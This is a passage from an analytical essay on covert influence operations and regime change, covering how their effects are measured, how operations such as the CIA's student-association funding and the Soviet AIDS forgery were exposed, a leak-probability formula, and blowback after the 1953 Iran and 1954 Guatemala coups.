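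In some campaigns, however, a reputation for success is part of the effect. A sponsor who wants citizens to distrust their institutions is helped by a widespread belief that foreign agents are manipulating those institutions. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Mirrors and myths*, Cormac argues that hype can turn a second-rate operation into a success. The historian Thomas Rid makes a similar argument about the Internet Research Agency, which produced less than 0.05 per cent of all election-related posts on Twitter in 2016. According to a review in Russia Matters, he thinks that Congressional Democrats turned the agency's work into a "success story" by publishing its Facebook advertisements, and that the real effect came from the press's overreaction. This is plausible, but Rid has no counterfactual for the press coverage either.

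### Counting what operators produce

Because effects are hard to measure, intelligence services have often counted their own output. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who defected, said superiors could easily evaluate a recruited journalist by the number of articles published, or an agent in parliament by the statements made there. He found the European peace movement much harder to assess. The KGB had been heavily involved, but he did not think the movement's growth was due to the KGB alone.

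Ladislav Bittman, the former Czechoslovak disinformation officer, wrote in 1985 that the KGB judged propaganda by how much public discussion it caused outside the Soviet bloc and by whether the target country changed its policies in a way that helped Moscow. The second test is closer to a measure of effect, though policies also change for other reasons. Cormac and colleagues report that the Reagan White House similarly evaluated its covert action against the Soviets mainly by monitoring the distribution of propaganda material.

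Today's equivalent is a dashboard showing how often people viewed, shared or commented on a post. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin accept that such figures help describe a campaign, but argue that they do not measure its influence. A person can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, or believe it without acting on it.

Suppose a million people see a post, one in ten takes it in, one in ten of those believes it, and one in ten of the believers acts on it. That leaves 1,000 people. If 950 of them would have done the same thing anyway, the post changed the behaviour of 50. The dashboard would show a million views whether the post had changed the behaviour of 50 people, 1,000 or none. These numbers are invented, but low rates of persuasion are common. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a review of 49 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising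 in American general elections had an average effect close to zero on voters' choice of candidate.

Hoyle and Šlerka think sceptics underestimate Russian disinformation. Much of their evidence consists of Western politicians and media repeating Russian claims. In one case, Russian state television falsely reported that a new weapon could disable any hostile plane or ship by jamming its electronics. British tabloids repeated the story, followed by Fox News, whose article was shared more than 27,000 times. This shows that the story spread, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of Russia.

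Their stronger argument is that the KGB expected its work to have a slow, cumulative effect, which a study lasting a few months could miss. This is a fair reason not to treat the Twitter study by Eady and colleagues as proof that Russian influence work does nothing. But researchers would have to rule out far more other causes over ten years than over eight months, so the argument gives little support to claims of a large effect.

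### Why operators exaggerate

The people who run a campaign know most about it, but they have reasons to overstate its success. Cormac and colleagues note that practitioners often try to quantify success to attract more funding, and that the demand for figures can push agencies towards easy wins that look good in a report but cause confusion later. Masick admits that she "prioritized looking better over getting better". She says she wanted to prove the worth of information work in a military whose other weapons have immediate effects. She had also tried to evaluate operations that she was running herself.

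The officials who receive these reports may not correct them. A former senior CIA officer told Cormac and colleagues that members of Congress want the operations they have supported to succeed, and use whatever favourable measures are available. Hired operatives also have a commercial motive, as Wanless (2020) observes in *On Disinformation*. One of them, Sepúlveda, judged his work by how fast his planted rumours spread. The same caution applies to AI-assisted campaigns whose operators reported their own results.

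Bittman admitted that his field had no reliable way to measure its effects. His admission is more credible than most serving officers' claims of success, because he had defected in 1968 and no longer had a budget to defend.

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and treat thin evidence as proof of failure. In 2022 the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined a network of covert pro-Western accounts and concluded that fake identities had gained little engagement or influence. Masick objects that they had only a limited sample, which Twitter and Meta had supplied after removing the accounts, and that they relied on figures such as follower counts. She also cites a study of American officials who argued with people on Arabic websites. The researchers noted that nobody could tell whether the arguments had convinced silent readers, who leave no trace of their reactions.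 Masick has a professional interest in defending such work, but she is right that a campaign that draws no replies may still have had an effect.

### The missing cases

All these judgements concern operations that someone has discovered, because an operation that nobody exposed and no government declassified cannot appear in a dataset. Bittman estimated that the Cold War saw more than ten thousand disinformation operations. Rid, who interviewed him for *What Is Disinformation?*, adds that the world has forgotten most of the last century's operations, including some of the most successful.

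The KGB called operations with no public side "silent" measures, and Rid thinks that some worked better because they stayed out of the press. In April 1972 the Stasi, East Germany's intelligence service, kept the West German chancellor in office by secretly engineering the result of a confidence vote in parliament. Scholars can count that operation as a success only because it eventually became public.

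An example with invented numbers shows how missing cases distort the figures. Suppose an intelligence service runs 100 operations and 40 succeed. Failures come to light more often because captured agents talk and disappointed allies complain, so historians learn about 45 of the 60 failures but only 10 of the 40 successes. Suppose also that journalists or foreign governments expose 30 of the 100 operations while they are still running, and that historians know about all 30.

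| Invented example | All operations | Operations historians know about |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 55 |
| Successes | 40 | 10 |
| Success rate | 40% | 18% |
| Exposed while running | 30 | 30 |
| Exposure rate | 30% | 55% |

Here the measured success rate is less than half the true one. The bias can also go the other way. If officials boast about their victories and burn the files on their failures, historians might learn about 32 successes and 18 failures, and measure a success rate of 64 per cent. Nobody can tell whether a measured success rate is too high or too low without knowing which kind of operation stays hidden.

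The exposure rate is too high in both versions because every missing operation stayed secret while it was running. The true rate is 30 per cent, but the first version gives 55 per cent and the second gives 60 per cent (30 out of 50). The bias would shrink or reverse only if historians had also lost track of many exposed operations, which is possible if Rid is right about how much people have forgotten.

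The problem is smaller for attempts at regime change, because a change of government is visible and O'Rourke could check her list against internal histories. It is much larger for online influence campaigns, because lists of them include only those that platforms or researchers caught. These lists probably exaggerate how often operators get caught, and they leave out how well the undetected campaigns did.

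### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a live campaign cannot wait decades for secret files to be released. In *The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo proposed a way to compare campaigns using only what outsiders can see at the time. His scale depends on how many platforms a campaign's content appears on and how many communities it reaches. A community here is a group of like-minded people, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper, who get their content from a common source. Nimmo later gave examples of each category in a chapter of Jackson, Smith and colleagues' (2022) guide to investigations.

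- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. An example is a group of automated Twitter accounts that repost one another while other users ignore them.
- Category Two: the content reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without attracting any real users.
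- Category Three: the content reaches several communities on several platforms. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, got this far in late 2020, when influencers in places such as Hong Kong and Venezuela began to spread its posts.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the content uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* included two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts in an article about Starbucks.
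- Category Five: celebrities or politicians amplify the content. Before the British election of 2019, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category Six: the campaign triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation known as Indian Chronicles had staged.

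A long campaign can move between categories. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two for most of its run and reached Category Five with the trade documents. The scale also helps investigators decide what to do. Nimmo suggests reporting a Category Three campaign to the platforms before telling the public, because press coverage could push it into Category Four.

Nimmo says that the scale measures potential impact. Many people may see content without being persuaded by it. Corbyn's party lost the election, but a Category Five rating doesn't show whether the documents won or lost it any votes. Category Six comes closer to measuring effects, since it can involve real action. But a campaign can also qualify by calling for violence that never happens, and officials may respond to a false story that hardly any voters believed.

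The scale can also give a low rating to an operation that worked. The Stasi's intervention in 1972 depended on a few votes in parliament and needed no public content, so it would not have registered. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* identifies a similar gap for campaigns that use AI to build relationships instead of seeking a mass audience. It proposes also measuring individual conversations between people and AI systems, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and the information contained in AI models. If AI-run personas befriended 200 members of a local party and persuaded them to choose a different candidate for a safe seat, the campaign could decide who entered parliament and still be rated Category One.

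## How were covert operations exposed?

Insiders exposed some covert operations by talking to journalists. Others were exposed because soldiers captured a crew, a rival government traced a false story to its source, or legislators opened secret files. The delay before exposure ranged from a few months to several decades, and the target government often knew about an operation well before the public did.

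### Insiders and journalists

From the early 1950s, the CIA secretly paid for much of the international work of the US National Student Association, a federation of American student governments. The agency wanted young Americans to compete with Communist delegates at international student meetings. A few officers of the association knew about the CIA funding and had signed secrecy agreements, but most of its staff and members believed the money came from charitable foundations.

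In 1966 Philip Sherburne, the president of the National Student Association, was trying to end its secret funding by the CIA. He told the association's fundraiser, Michael Wood, why certain foundations were so generous, and Wood took the story to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine in California. In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, had publicly named several that passed on money for the CIA. The magazine's reporters could compare those names with the association's donors, so they didn't have to rely only on Wood's account, which the CIA could easily have denied. In February 1967, shortly before the article came out, the association admitted the relationship.

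Reporters at other newspapers then traced the same foundations to other organisations the CIA was funding. The agency had used the same channels for many recipients, so one leak exposed many operations. The association's secret had lasted about 15 years, even though it elected new officers every year and a few of them had to be told.

### Captured people and equipment

On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing Sandinista government. Three of the four men aboard died. The fourth, an American cargo handler named Eugene Hasenfus, escaped using a parachute he had brought, and soldiers captured him the next day. The government soon presented him to the international press, and he said he believed he was working for the CIA.

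American officials denied any government connection to the plane, but the wreck contained papers linking the crew to Southern Air Transport, an airline the CIA had once owned. Reporters then obtained telephone records from the crew's houses in El Salvador, which listed calls to Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff. The plane belonged to a secret supply network that became part of the Iran-Contra affair.

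Hasenfus was partly wrong about his employer. North directed the nominally private network from the White House, with help from some CIA officers. The capture showed within days that Americans were arming the Contras, but investigators needed months to establish who had sent them. Captured crews often provide limited evidence because most know their own task and immediate superiors but little about the sponsor.

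The target of an operation usually has reason to publicise a capture. In the debate on covert regime change by Rovner and colleagues, Jon Lindsay argued that a government fighting for survival cares more about the outcome than the sponsor does, so it can disclose the attempt with some confidence that the sponsor will not escalate. Communist governments in Eastern Europe paraded captured agents in mock trials. Many of these agents came from an organisation run by Reinhard Gehlen, a former German military intelligence chief who worked with the CIA.

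### Investigations by rival governments

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter supposedly written by an American scientist. It claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, a military laboratory in Maryland. The forgery attracted little notice until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the claim and cited *Patriot*. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

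The Active Measures Working Group, a small committee of officials from the State Department, the CIA and other American agencies, had worked since 1981 to expose Soviet campaigns of this kind. American embassies sent in copies of suspicious articles, and the group compared them to work out where each claim had started and who was repeating it. In 1987 the group published a report on the AIDS campaign. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, complained about the report to the American secretary of state that October. American officials had also warned that the campaign would endanger joint AIDS research. Soviet scientists publicly disowned the claim, and the Soviet press largely dropped it.

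A false story has to spread to work, so investigators can start from the published copies, whereas a secret payment leaves no such trail. For the story that the United States created the AIDS virus, the copies showed only that Soviet outlets were promoting it. Firmer evidence of who had planned it came later. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's part. Historians also found a September 1985 message in Bulgarian archives in which KGB officers told their Bulgarian colleagues about the campaign and its purpose.

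*Going on the Offensive*, from the Washington institute CSIS, calls the Reagan administration's wider information campaign against the Soviet Union effective and recommends it as a model. The AIDS case partly supports this assessment. Publicity gave Moscow a reason to stop, but it came four years after the first letter, and people kept repeating the claim long after the Soviet press had dropped it.

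Exposure also lets the target punish the sponsor. Riehle (2024) reports in *Ignorance, indifference, or incompetence* that governments expelled hundreds of Soviet embassy staff during the Cold War after discovering Moscow's part in influence operations. He adds that targets of Russian operations often reveal them in the hope of deterring more. After the 2016 election, for example, the American government declassified an intelligence assessment of Russian interference, although this meant admitting weaknesses in its own security.

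People who know that a government wanted a rival gone and had the means to remove him may suspect it as soon as he falls, even without a document or a defector. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2025) use a mathematical model to show how a sponsor can weaken this inference by pairing the effective covert action with a public one that has little effect, which gives observers another explanation for the result. A government might impose mild trade sanctions while secretly paying for a coup, and later credit the sanctions. Joseph and Malis illustrate the idea with the American operation in Guatemala in 1954.

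### Official inquiries

Investigators with legal powers can find operations that left no trace outside the government. In September 1960 a CIA scientist carried poison to the Congo for use against Patrice Lumumba. Nobody used it, and Lumumba's Congolese and Belgian enemies killed him in January 1961, so the plot left outsiders almost nothing to investigate.

The Church Committee made the plot public in November 1975. It had obtained the CIA's cables, and the officer who had received the poison testified that he later threw it into the Congo River. A reporter would have struggled to get this evidence, but news reporting did start the inquiry. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh revealed in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up the committee a month later.

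This route was slow and depended on American politics. The report came fifteen years after the plot, and the public learned of the plot only after a different scandal led senators to investigate. Few other governments have given their legislators comparable access to secret files, which is one reason so much of the evidence on covert action is American.

### How many operations stayed secret

O'Rourke built her list from declassified government documents, so all 64 covert attempts on it are now public, and her data cannot show how many others stayed secret. She describes some of the attempts as "just now coming to light", which shows that exposure can take decades.

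O'Rourke's list of such attempts is about three times as long as the largest earlier academic list. Earlier scholars may have overlooked cases that journalists had already described, or used a narrower definition, so the difference does not show that the additional cases were secret until O'Rourke found them. Soviet intelligence also knew about many Western operations at the time.

O'Rourke credits American declassification rules, congressional inquiries and press coverage for how much researchers can now see of covert operations. A list of known operations by a country without these would probably be shorter, even if that country had run just as many.

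### Communications technology

The chance of exposure also depended on where an operation took place. A witness who saw foreign officers meeting a rebel commander could do little with the information if the nearest telephone was two days away.

Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, tested whether American leaders took into account the risk that communications networks would expose covert operations. They used a dataset of declassified American military and electoral interventions against governments during the Cold War, and measured the density of communications networks in five ways. By all five measures, leaders were less likely to prefer covert action to the alternatives in countries with denser networks.

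Countries with many telephones and radios also tended to be richer and have stronger governments, which might have deterred leaders from covert action for other reasons. The result held in placebo tests and under changes to the statistical model, which makes other explanations less likely but does not rule them all out.

If Joseph and Poznansky are right, leaders avoided many of the places where witnesses could easily have exposed them, so the operations they approved were the safer ones. Past exposure rates would then understate the danger of running an operation in a well-connected country.

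Joseph and Poznansky suggest that covert operations in the Cold War style may be a thing of the past. Anyone with a phone can now produce evidence that once required a spy or a reporter. De Buchet, for example, describes how people in 2014 proved that Russian troops were in eastern Ukraine by sharing photographs from their smartphones on social media.

However, the same technology makes other operations easier to hide. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* explains that covert action once had to stay small, because an effective operation had to remain deniable "for a crucial time period". The internet offers relative anonymity and reaches many people almost at once, so a sponsor can now work on a much larger scale. The two views are compatible because bystanders can photograph a column of troops but not an invented person on a website.

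### Leaks into share prices

Secrets can also reach people who keep quiet and profit from them. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) looked for signs of this in the share prices of companies that stood to gain from American-backed coups.

"Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information" studies Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. In each country, the CIA had tried to change the government, the planning documents were now public, and the government had seized property from a company listed on a stock exchange. After a successful coup, the company usually got its property back. If the planning was secret, the company's shares should not have moved when officials in Washington, London or Brussels secretly approved a coup.

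The researchers used official timelines to identify 22 secret events, most of them decisions, such as a president's approval of a coup or the allocation of at least $1 million to one. They counted decisions that made a coup less likely as negative. They then measured each company's "abnormal return", the part of the change in its share price that general market movements did not explain.

Companies that had lost more property had more to gain, so Dube and colleagues adjusted for the share of each company's market value that the government had seized. They estimated that shares in a company that had lost everything would have risen by an average of 9.4 per cent (95 per cent interval: about 4 to 15 per cent) in the four days beginning with a secret authorisation. The typical company in the study had lost about 18 per cent of its value to seizure, so its estimated gain was less than 2 per cent.

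For a company that had lost everything, the estimated four-day rise was 22.7 per cent in the Congo, 16.5 in Guatemala and 7.4 in Iran. The rise in Chile was small and could easily have been chance, and there was virtually no effect in Cuba. Dube and colleagues suggest that traders either already knew from the newspapers that an invasion of Cuba was coming or doubted that it would succeed.

Something other than a leak might have moved the prices, and the study tests several possibilities:

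- Public news: secret decisions might have coincided with public events in the target country. After adjusting for such events and for newspaper coverage, the estimate was still 7.2 per cent. It was 12.5 per cent when the researchers dropped every day on which *The New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader.
- Changes in the industry: shares in similar companies that the coups would not have helped showed no significant rise.
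- Earlier trends: prices showed no trend in the 20 days before the decisions. When the researchers moved the dates forwards or backwards by between 5 and 40 days, the effect disappeared.
- Chance: returns after 18 of the 22 events were above the median for an earlier period. This would happen by luck less than half of one per cent of the time.

Decisions to call off a coup provide further evidence. The estimated share price of a company that had lost everything fell 11.7 per cent in the four days after such a decision. A general expectation that Washington would eventually act could explain a gradual rise in prices, but not a fall after officials secretly changed their minds.

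This is good evidence that information leaked, at least in Guatemala, Iran and the Congo. It rests on only five countries, though, and traders may have noticed signs that never reached *The New York Times*, such as a diplomat's sudden departure. Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, but they describe close ties between officials and the companies. For instance, the Belgian minister who helped plan action against Lumumba was the nephew of an administrator of Union Minière, the mining company whose shares they studied.

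The price movements would have been little use as a warning to the target. In the Guatemalan case, the estimate implies that shares in United Fruit, the American company whose land the government had seized, rose about 2.4 per cent over four days. Shares can easily move that much for ordinary reasons. The researchers could recognise the pattern only because the CIA had since released the dates of the decisions.

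### How the number of insiders affects the risk

The student association's secret came out because one person who knew it told another, who told a magazine. In principle, every additional person who knows a secret increases the risk of a leak. The physicist David Robert Grimes turned this idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the reasoning applies equally to real covert operations.

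The probability that a secret leaks within *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the probability that each of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that everyone does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Subtracting this from 1 gives φ, the chance that at least one person exposes it that year. The first part of the formula accumulates that risk over *t* years.

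Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. The lowest estimate, 4.09 in a million, came from PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after it had run for about six years. Grimes assumed that the programme had an even chance of being exposed by then and that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it. The highest estimate, about 60 times larger, came from misconduct in the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) forensic laboratory.

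The table compares an operation with 1,000 witting people and one with 20, over ten years.

| Witting people | Chance of a leak, low estimate of *p* | Chance of a leak, high estimate of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 4.8% |

With the low estimate, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 20 reduces the risk of exposure from about 4 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. With the high estimate, the proportional reduction is smaller, but the sponsor gains much more because exposure goes from likely to unlikely.

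The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It implied that the chance that a leak had occurred could fall as people who knew the secret died, but a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced *t*φ with an integral that adds up the risk at each moment. The correction does not change the results for groups of constant size, such as those in the table.

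A smaller flaw is that the formula treats φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks in a year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare, so correcting this would noticeably change only one figure in the table, from 89 to 91 per cent.

The estimates of *p* are a much bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. If many similar secrets never came out, the real value of *p* is lower. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole agencies when far fewer people could have known the secret, which makes the estimate too low. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, the estimate of *p* would be about 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and says that he chose large numbers to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

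The low estimate understates the risk of exposure for most covert operations. It implies that 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years, whereas the CIA's secret at the student association lasted about 15. One case cannot establish a rate, but this one suggests that the 4 per cent in the table is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that any leak exposes the whole operation. An intelligence officer with a career to protect may be far less likely to talk than a student who has just learned that his employer deceived him. The share-price study also suggests that information about several coups leaked to traders without becoming public. Hagen notes that even public confessions often fail to convince experts or the press. Wood's account might also have failed to convince them if Patman had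 not already named the foundations.

Most importantly, the formula covers only leaks by insiders. The missile that brought down Hasenfus's plane would have exposed the operation no matter how few people knew about it, and the Active Measures Working Group traced the AIDS story without help from anyone who planned it.

Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 3 per cent chance each year of exposing an operation, whatever its size. Over ten years, that alone gives a 26 per cent chance of exposure. If Grimes's low estimate for leaks is added, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 20 reduces the total chance only from about 29 per cent to 26 per cent.

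If a sponsor replaced those 980 people with AI systems, the risk of exposure would therefore fall much only if insiders were the main source of it. The risk might not fall at all if the systems left traces that made the campaign easier for outsiders to detect.

### When exposure did not matter

An operation can succeed even if it is later exposed, because many operations need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. The Church Committee published its account of the CIA's spending on Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign in Chile five years after Frei had completed a full term as president. Hagen, citing the philosopher David Coady, argues that conspiracies in general often need only temporary and imperfect secrecy.

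A sponsor may also want its role to be known. In 2006 assassins poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London with a radioactive substance that left a trail across the city. In 2018 Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill another former officer, Sergei Skripal, in England with a nerve agent that Riehle says only Russia had manufactured. A review in Diplomatic Courier of Rory Cormac's book *How to Stage a Coup* argues that both operations sent former spies the message that Moscow could reach them. Exposure can also make people wonder how many other operations have gone undetected.

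Riehle considers this explanation but gives two others for why Russian operations are exposed so often. Operators make mistakes, and leaders misjudge how other countries will react. He thinks misjudgement played a part in the Skripal case, after which more than 30 countries expelled nearly 150 people from Russian embassies. He believes Moscow had not expected this reaction and that the death of one traitor could hardly have been worth it.

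It is hard to tell afterwards whether a sponsor wanted exposure or merely tolerated it, because a government whose agents have bungled an operation has good reason to appear unconcerned. The expulsions that followed the attack on Skripal harmed Russia, but they do not show that its leaders regretted the publicity. They may have valued the warning to other defectors more than the embassy staff they lost.

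Sometimes the target of a covert operation helps keep it secret. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were flying combat missions against their aircraft, but they said nothing in public because they feared the news would create pressure to widen the war. Moscow had failed to hide its involvement from Washington, but both governments still had a reason to hide it from the American public.

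## What blowback followed?

In March 1954 Donald Wilber, who had helped to plan the previous year's coup in Iran, finished a secret history of it for the CIA. In its lessons from the coup, quoted by The Intercept, the agency told officers to keep in mind the "possibilities of blowback against the United States" and warned that few operations were "as explosive as this type". According to Johnson's *Blowback* (2001), this was the first use of the word, which means harm that an operation later brings on its sponsor or the sponsor's own public.

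Chalmers Johnson, a political scientist who had once advised the CIA, was writing about operations that a government hides from its own citizens, who then cannot understand why foreigners are angry with them. Wilber's history stayed secret for 46 years. The National Security Archive sued for this history and one other, and the CIA released one sentence out of 339 pages (Byrne, 2000). A former official then gave Wilber's history to *The New York Times*.

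Most of the harm from covert operations fell on people in the target countries. This harm counts as blowback only if it later affects the sponsor too.

### Iran after 1953

Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, nationalised the country's British-owned oil industry in 1951. In MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski concludes from Wilber's history that the CIA planned and carried out the coup against Mossadegh, with some British help. In April 1953 the agency gave its Tehran office $1 million to bring him down. Its agents spread propaganda that he was hostile to religion, and the history describes a "sham bombing" of a clergyman's house meant to turn the clergy against him.

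The first attempt failed on the night of 15 August, and the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, fled the country. The CIA team improvised, and four days later its Iranian agents led and incited the crowds that drove Mossadegh from office. Wilber called the demonstrations only "partially spontaneous". *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) concludes that various Iranian factions took part in the coup but that it would have been impossible without the CIA and British intelligence.

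The coup removed a prime minister whom American planners knew to be popular and restored a shah who then built a dictatorship. It is much less clear how far the coup caused the revolution that overthrew him in 1979. The revolution might not have happened without the coup, but it was not inevitable, because much of what the shah and his allies did in the 25 years between was also a matter of choice. He banned opposition, pushed through a land reform that angered many clerics, and spent the revenue from the 1970s oil boom in ways that drove up prices. American presidents armed him and helped train his secret police.

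The coup's influence on the hostage crisis is easier to trace, because the memory of the coup was one of the causes. In October 1979 President Carter let the exiled shah enter the United States for medical treatment. Many Iranians remembered that the shah had also fled in 1953 and that the CIA had brought him back. On 4 November students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and some said they feared a second coup. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days.

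The historian Hal Brands has argued that the coup was still worthwhile for Washington because it secured 25 years of rule by a friendly shah. Denison (2020), in *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business*, replies that it also fed the anti-American feeling behind the revolution and contributed to 41 years of hostility. Who is right depends partly on what would have happened if the CIA had done nothing. In January 1953, CIA analysts warned that if existing trends continued beyond that year, the government's authority would probably break down, and the communist Tudeh Party could then gradually take control. *The Battle for Iran*, a later internal CIA history by Corrigan, likewise describes Iran in late 1952 as "sliding toward economic and political chaos".

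If the analysts were right, the alternative to the shah might have been worse for the United States. But foreign governments caused some of the chaos. Britain had organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and by the summer of 1953 the CIA was making what its own history called an "all-out" effort to destabilise the government.

### Guatemala after 1954

A year later the CIA helped overthrow Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, whose government was redistributing land. The agency armed a small force of exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas and ran a radio station that exaggerated their strength. Árbenz resigned when his army would not fight for him. Castillo Armas took power and reversed most of the land reform. An assassin killed him in 1957.

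Downes and O'Rourke write in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (2025) that the military government that followed in Guatemala arrested thousands of opponents, and that the country went through 36 years of civil war. The war killed an estimated 200,000 people.

The blowback began six years after the coup, when junior officers in Guatemala rebelled in November 1960. They rebelled partly because the president had let the CIA train Cuban exiles there for the Bay of Pigs invasion. Some of the defeated rebels went on to found the first guerrilla groups. The covert preparations for the Bay of Pigs therefore helped start the war that people usually blame on the coup.

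The worst killing came in the early 1980s, when the army destroyed hundreds of Mayan villages. Guatemalan generals chose that campaign nearly three decades after Árbenz fell, and by then the United States had spent years training and equipping their forces. The coup made a war more likely by ending a legal attempt at land reform and putting the army at the centre of politics, but it does not explain why this war was so much deadlier than those in neighbouring countries.

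The United States itself suffered less from its operation in Guatemala than from the one in Iran. But Guatemala left the CIA overconfident, and the agency put several veterans of that operation in charge of the Bay of Pigs. Downes and O'Rourke argue that the exposure of American operations across Latin America also left a lasting distrust, which Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, regularly used to portray American pressure on him as a continuation of the same interference.

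### What happened after other attempts

Two famous cases cannot show what usually happens. O'Rourke's study of American regime change during the Cold War compared target countries in the ten years after each covert attempt with countries where the United States had not tried to change the government.

She measured three kinds of violence: military disputes, civil wars and mass killings. In a military dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, short of war. She defined mass killing as state agents intentionally killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group.

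| Chance within ten years | No attempt | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the state | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

These raw figures might only reflect Washington's choice of countries that were already troubled. To reduce this problem, O'Rourke matched each country that had an attempt with two that had none but were similar in characteristics likely to affect the outcome. For military disputes, these included the country's military strength, its distance from the United States, its alliances, and whether the two had clashed in the previous 20 years. For civil war, they included wealth, population, mountainous terrain and earlier wars.

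After matching, failed attempts were still associated with a clear increase in all three kinds of violence, but successful attempts were not. The estimated effect of success on military disputes and civil war was slightly below zero, though too uncertain to mean much.

These percentages come from small numbers. A military dispute followed one of 18 successful attempts (5.6 per cent) and 18 of 36 failed ones (50 per cent). Using the same method as for the success rates earlier, the 95 per cent interval is 1 to 26 per cent for successful attempts and 34 to 66 per cent for failed ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

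Votes in the United Nations General Assembly followed a similar pattern. Governments that survived an American attempt voted less often with the United States and more often with the Soviet Union over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Where the American-backed side won, voting mostly did not change, though those countries seemed less likely to vote with the United States after 15 and 20 years.

### Why new leaders disappointed their sponsors

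Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, attribute the disappointing results of successful operations to a conflict of interest between the sponsor and the leader it installs. The sponsor wants its policies carried out, but they are often unpopular in the leader's country, and the leader wants to stay in office. A leader who drops the policies angers the sponsor, while one who adopts them looks like a puppet and may fall to opponents who hate the sponsor even more.

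Their main example is Rwanda, which in 1997 helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around Kabila, and in 1998 he sent them home. Rwanda invaded within weeks. Most of its help to Kabila had been military and not very secret, but leaders who come to power through covert help face the same pressures. O'Rourke found that about half the leaders installed by American covert operations later lost power violently, through assassination, revolution or another coup.

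South Vietnam in 1963 shows how a change of leader can draw the sponsor in further. The United States encouraged generals to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem, hoping for a stronger ally against the communists. The generals killed him and then plotted against one another. Denison argues that the instability led President Johnson to take over more and more of the war. This is probably part of the explanation, but the war might have grown under Diem too, since about 16,000 American military advisers were already in the country when he died and the communists were gaining ground.

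### Effects on democracy and incomes

Evidence that covert intervention damaged democracy is more mixed. O'Rourke measured it on a scale from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. Over ten years, countries without an American attempt at regime change rose by an average of 0.73 points. Countries where the American-backed side took power fell by 0.79, partly because six of the coups removed democratic governments. Countries where the attempt failed rose by about 1.5. But when O'Rourke matched similar countries, she found no consistent effect.

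An average over all her cases may hide damage, because the operations had different purposes. About one in ten aimed to replace an elected government with an autocrat, slightly more aimed to bring democracy to a dictatorship, and most aimed at neither. There is little reason to expect a campaign fund for Italian Christian Democrats and a military coup in Latin America to have the same effect on democracy.

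Absher, Grier and Grier (2023), in *The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America*, avoided this problem by studying only five countries, all in Latin America, where they judged that the CIA had brought about regime change. They found moderate falls in income per person and large falls in democracy, the rule of law, freedom of speech and civil liberties.

Levin, who estimated how many votes foreign help moves, also found that covert election interventions raised the risk of democratic breakdown in the target country, and that interventions the public knew about were associated with more domestic terrorism. If so, even election help, the gentlest common method and the one with the best short-term record, can do lasting damage. But great powers choose elections in which they think much is at stake, and some of those countries would have been fragile anyway.

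### Were the targets already unstable?

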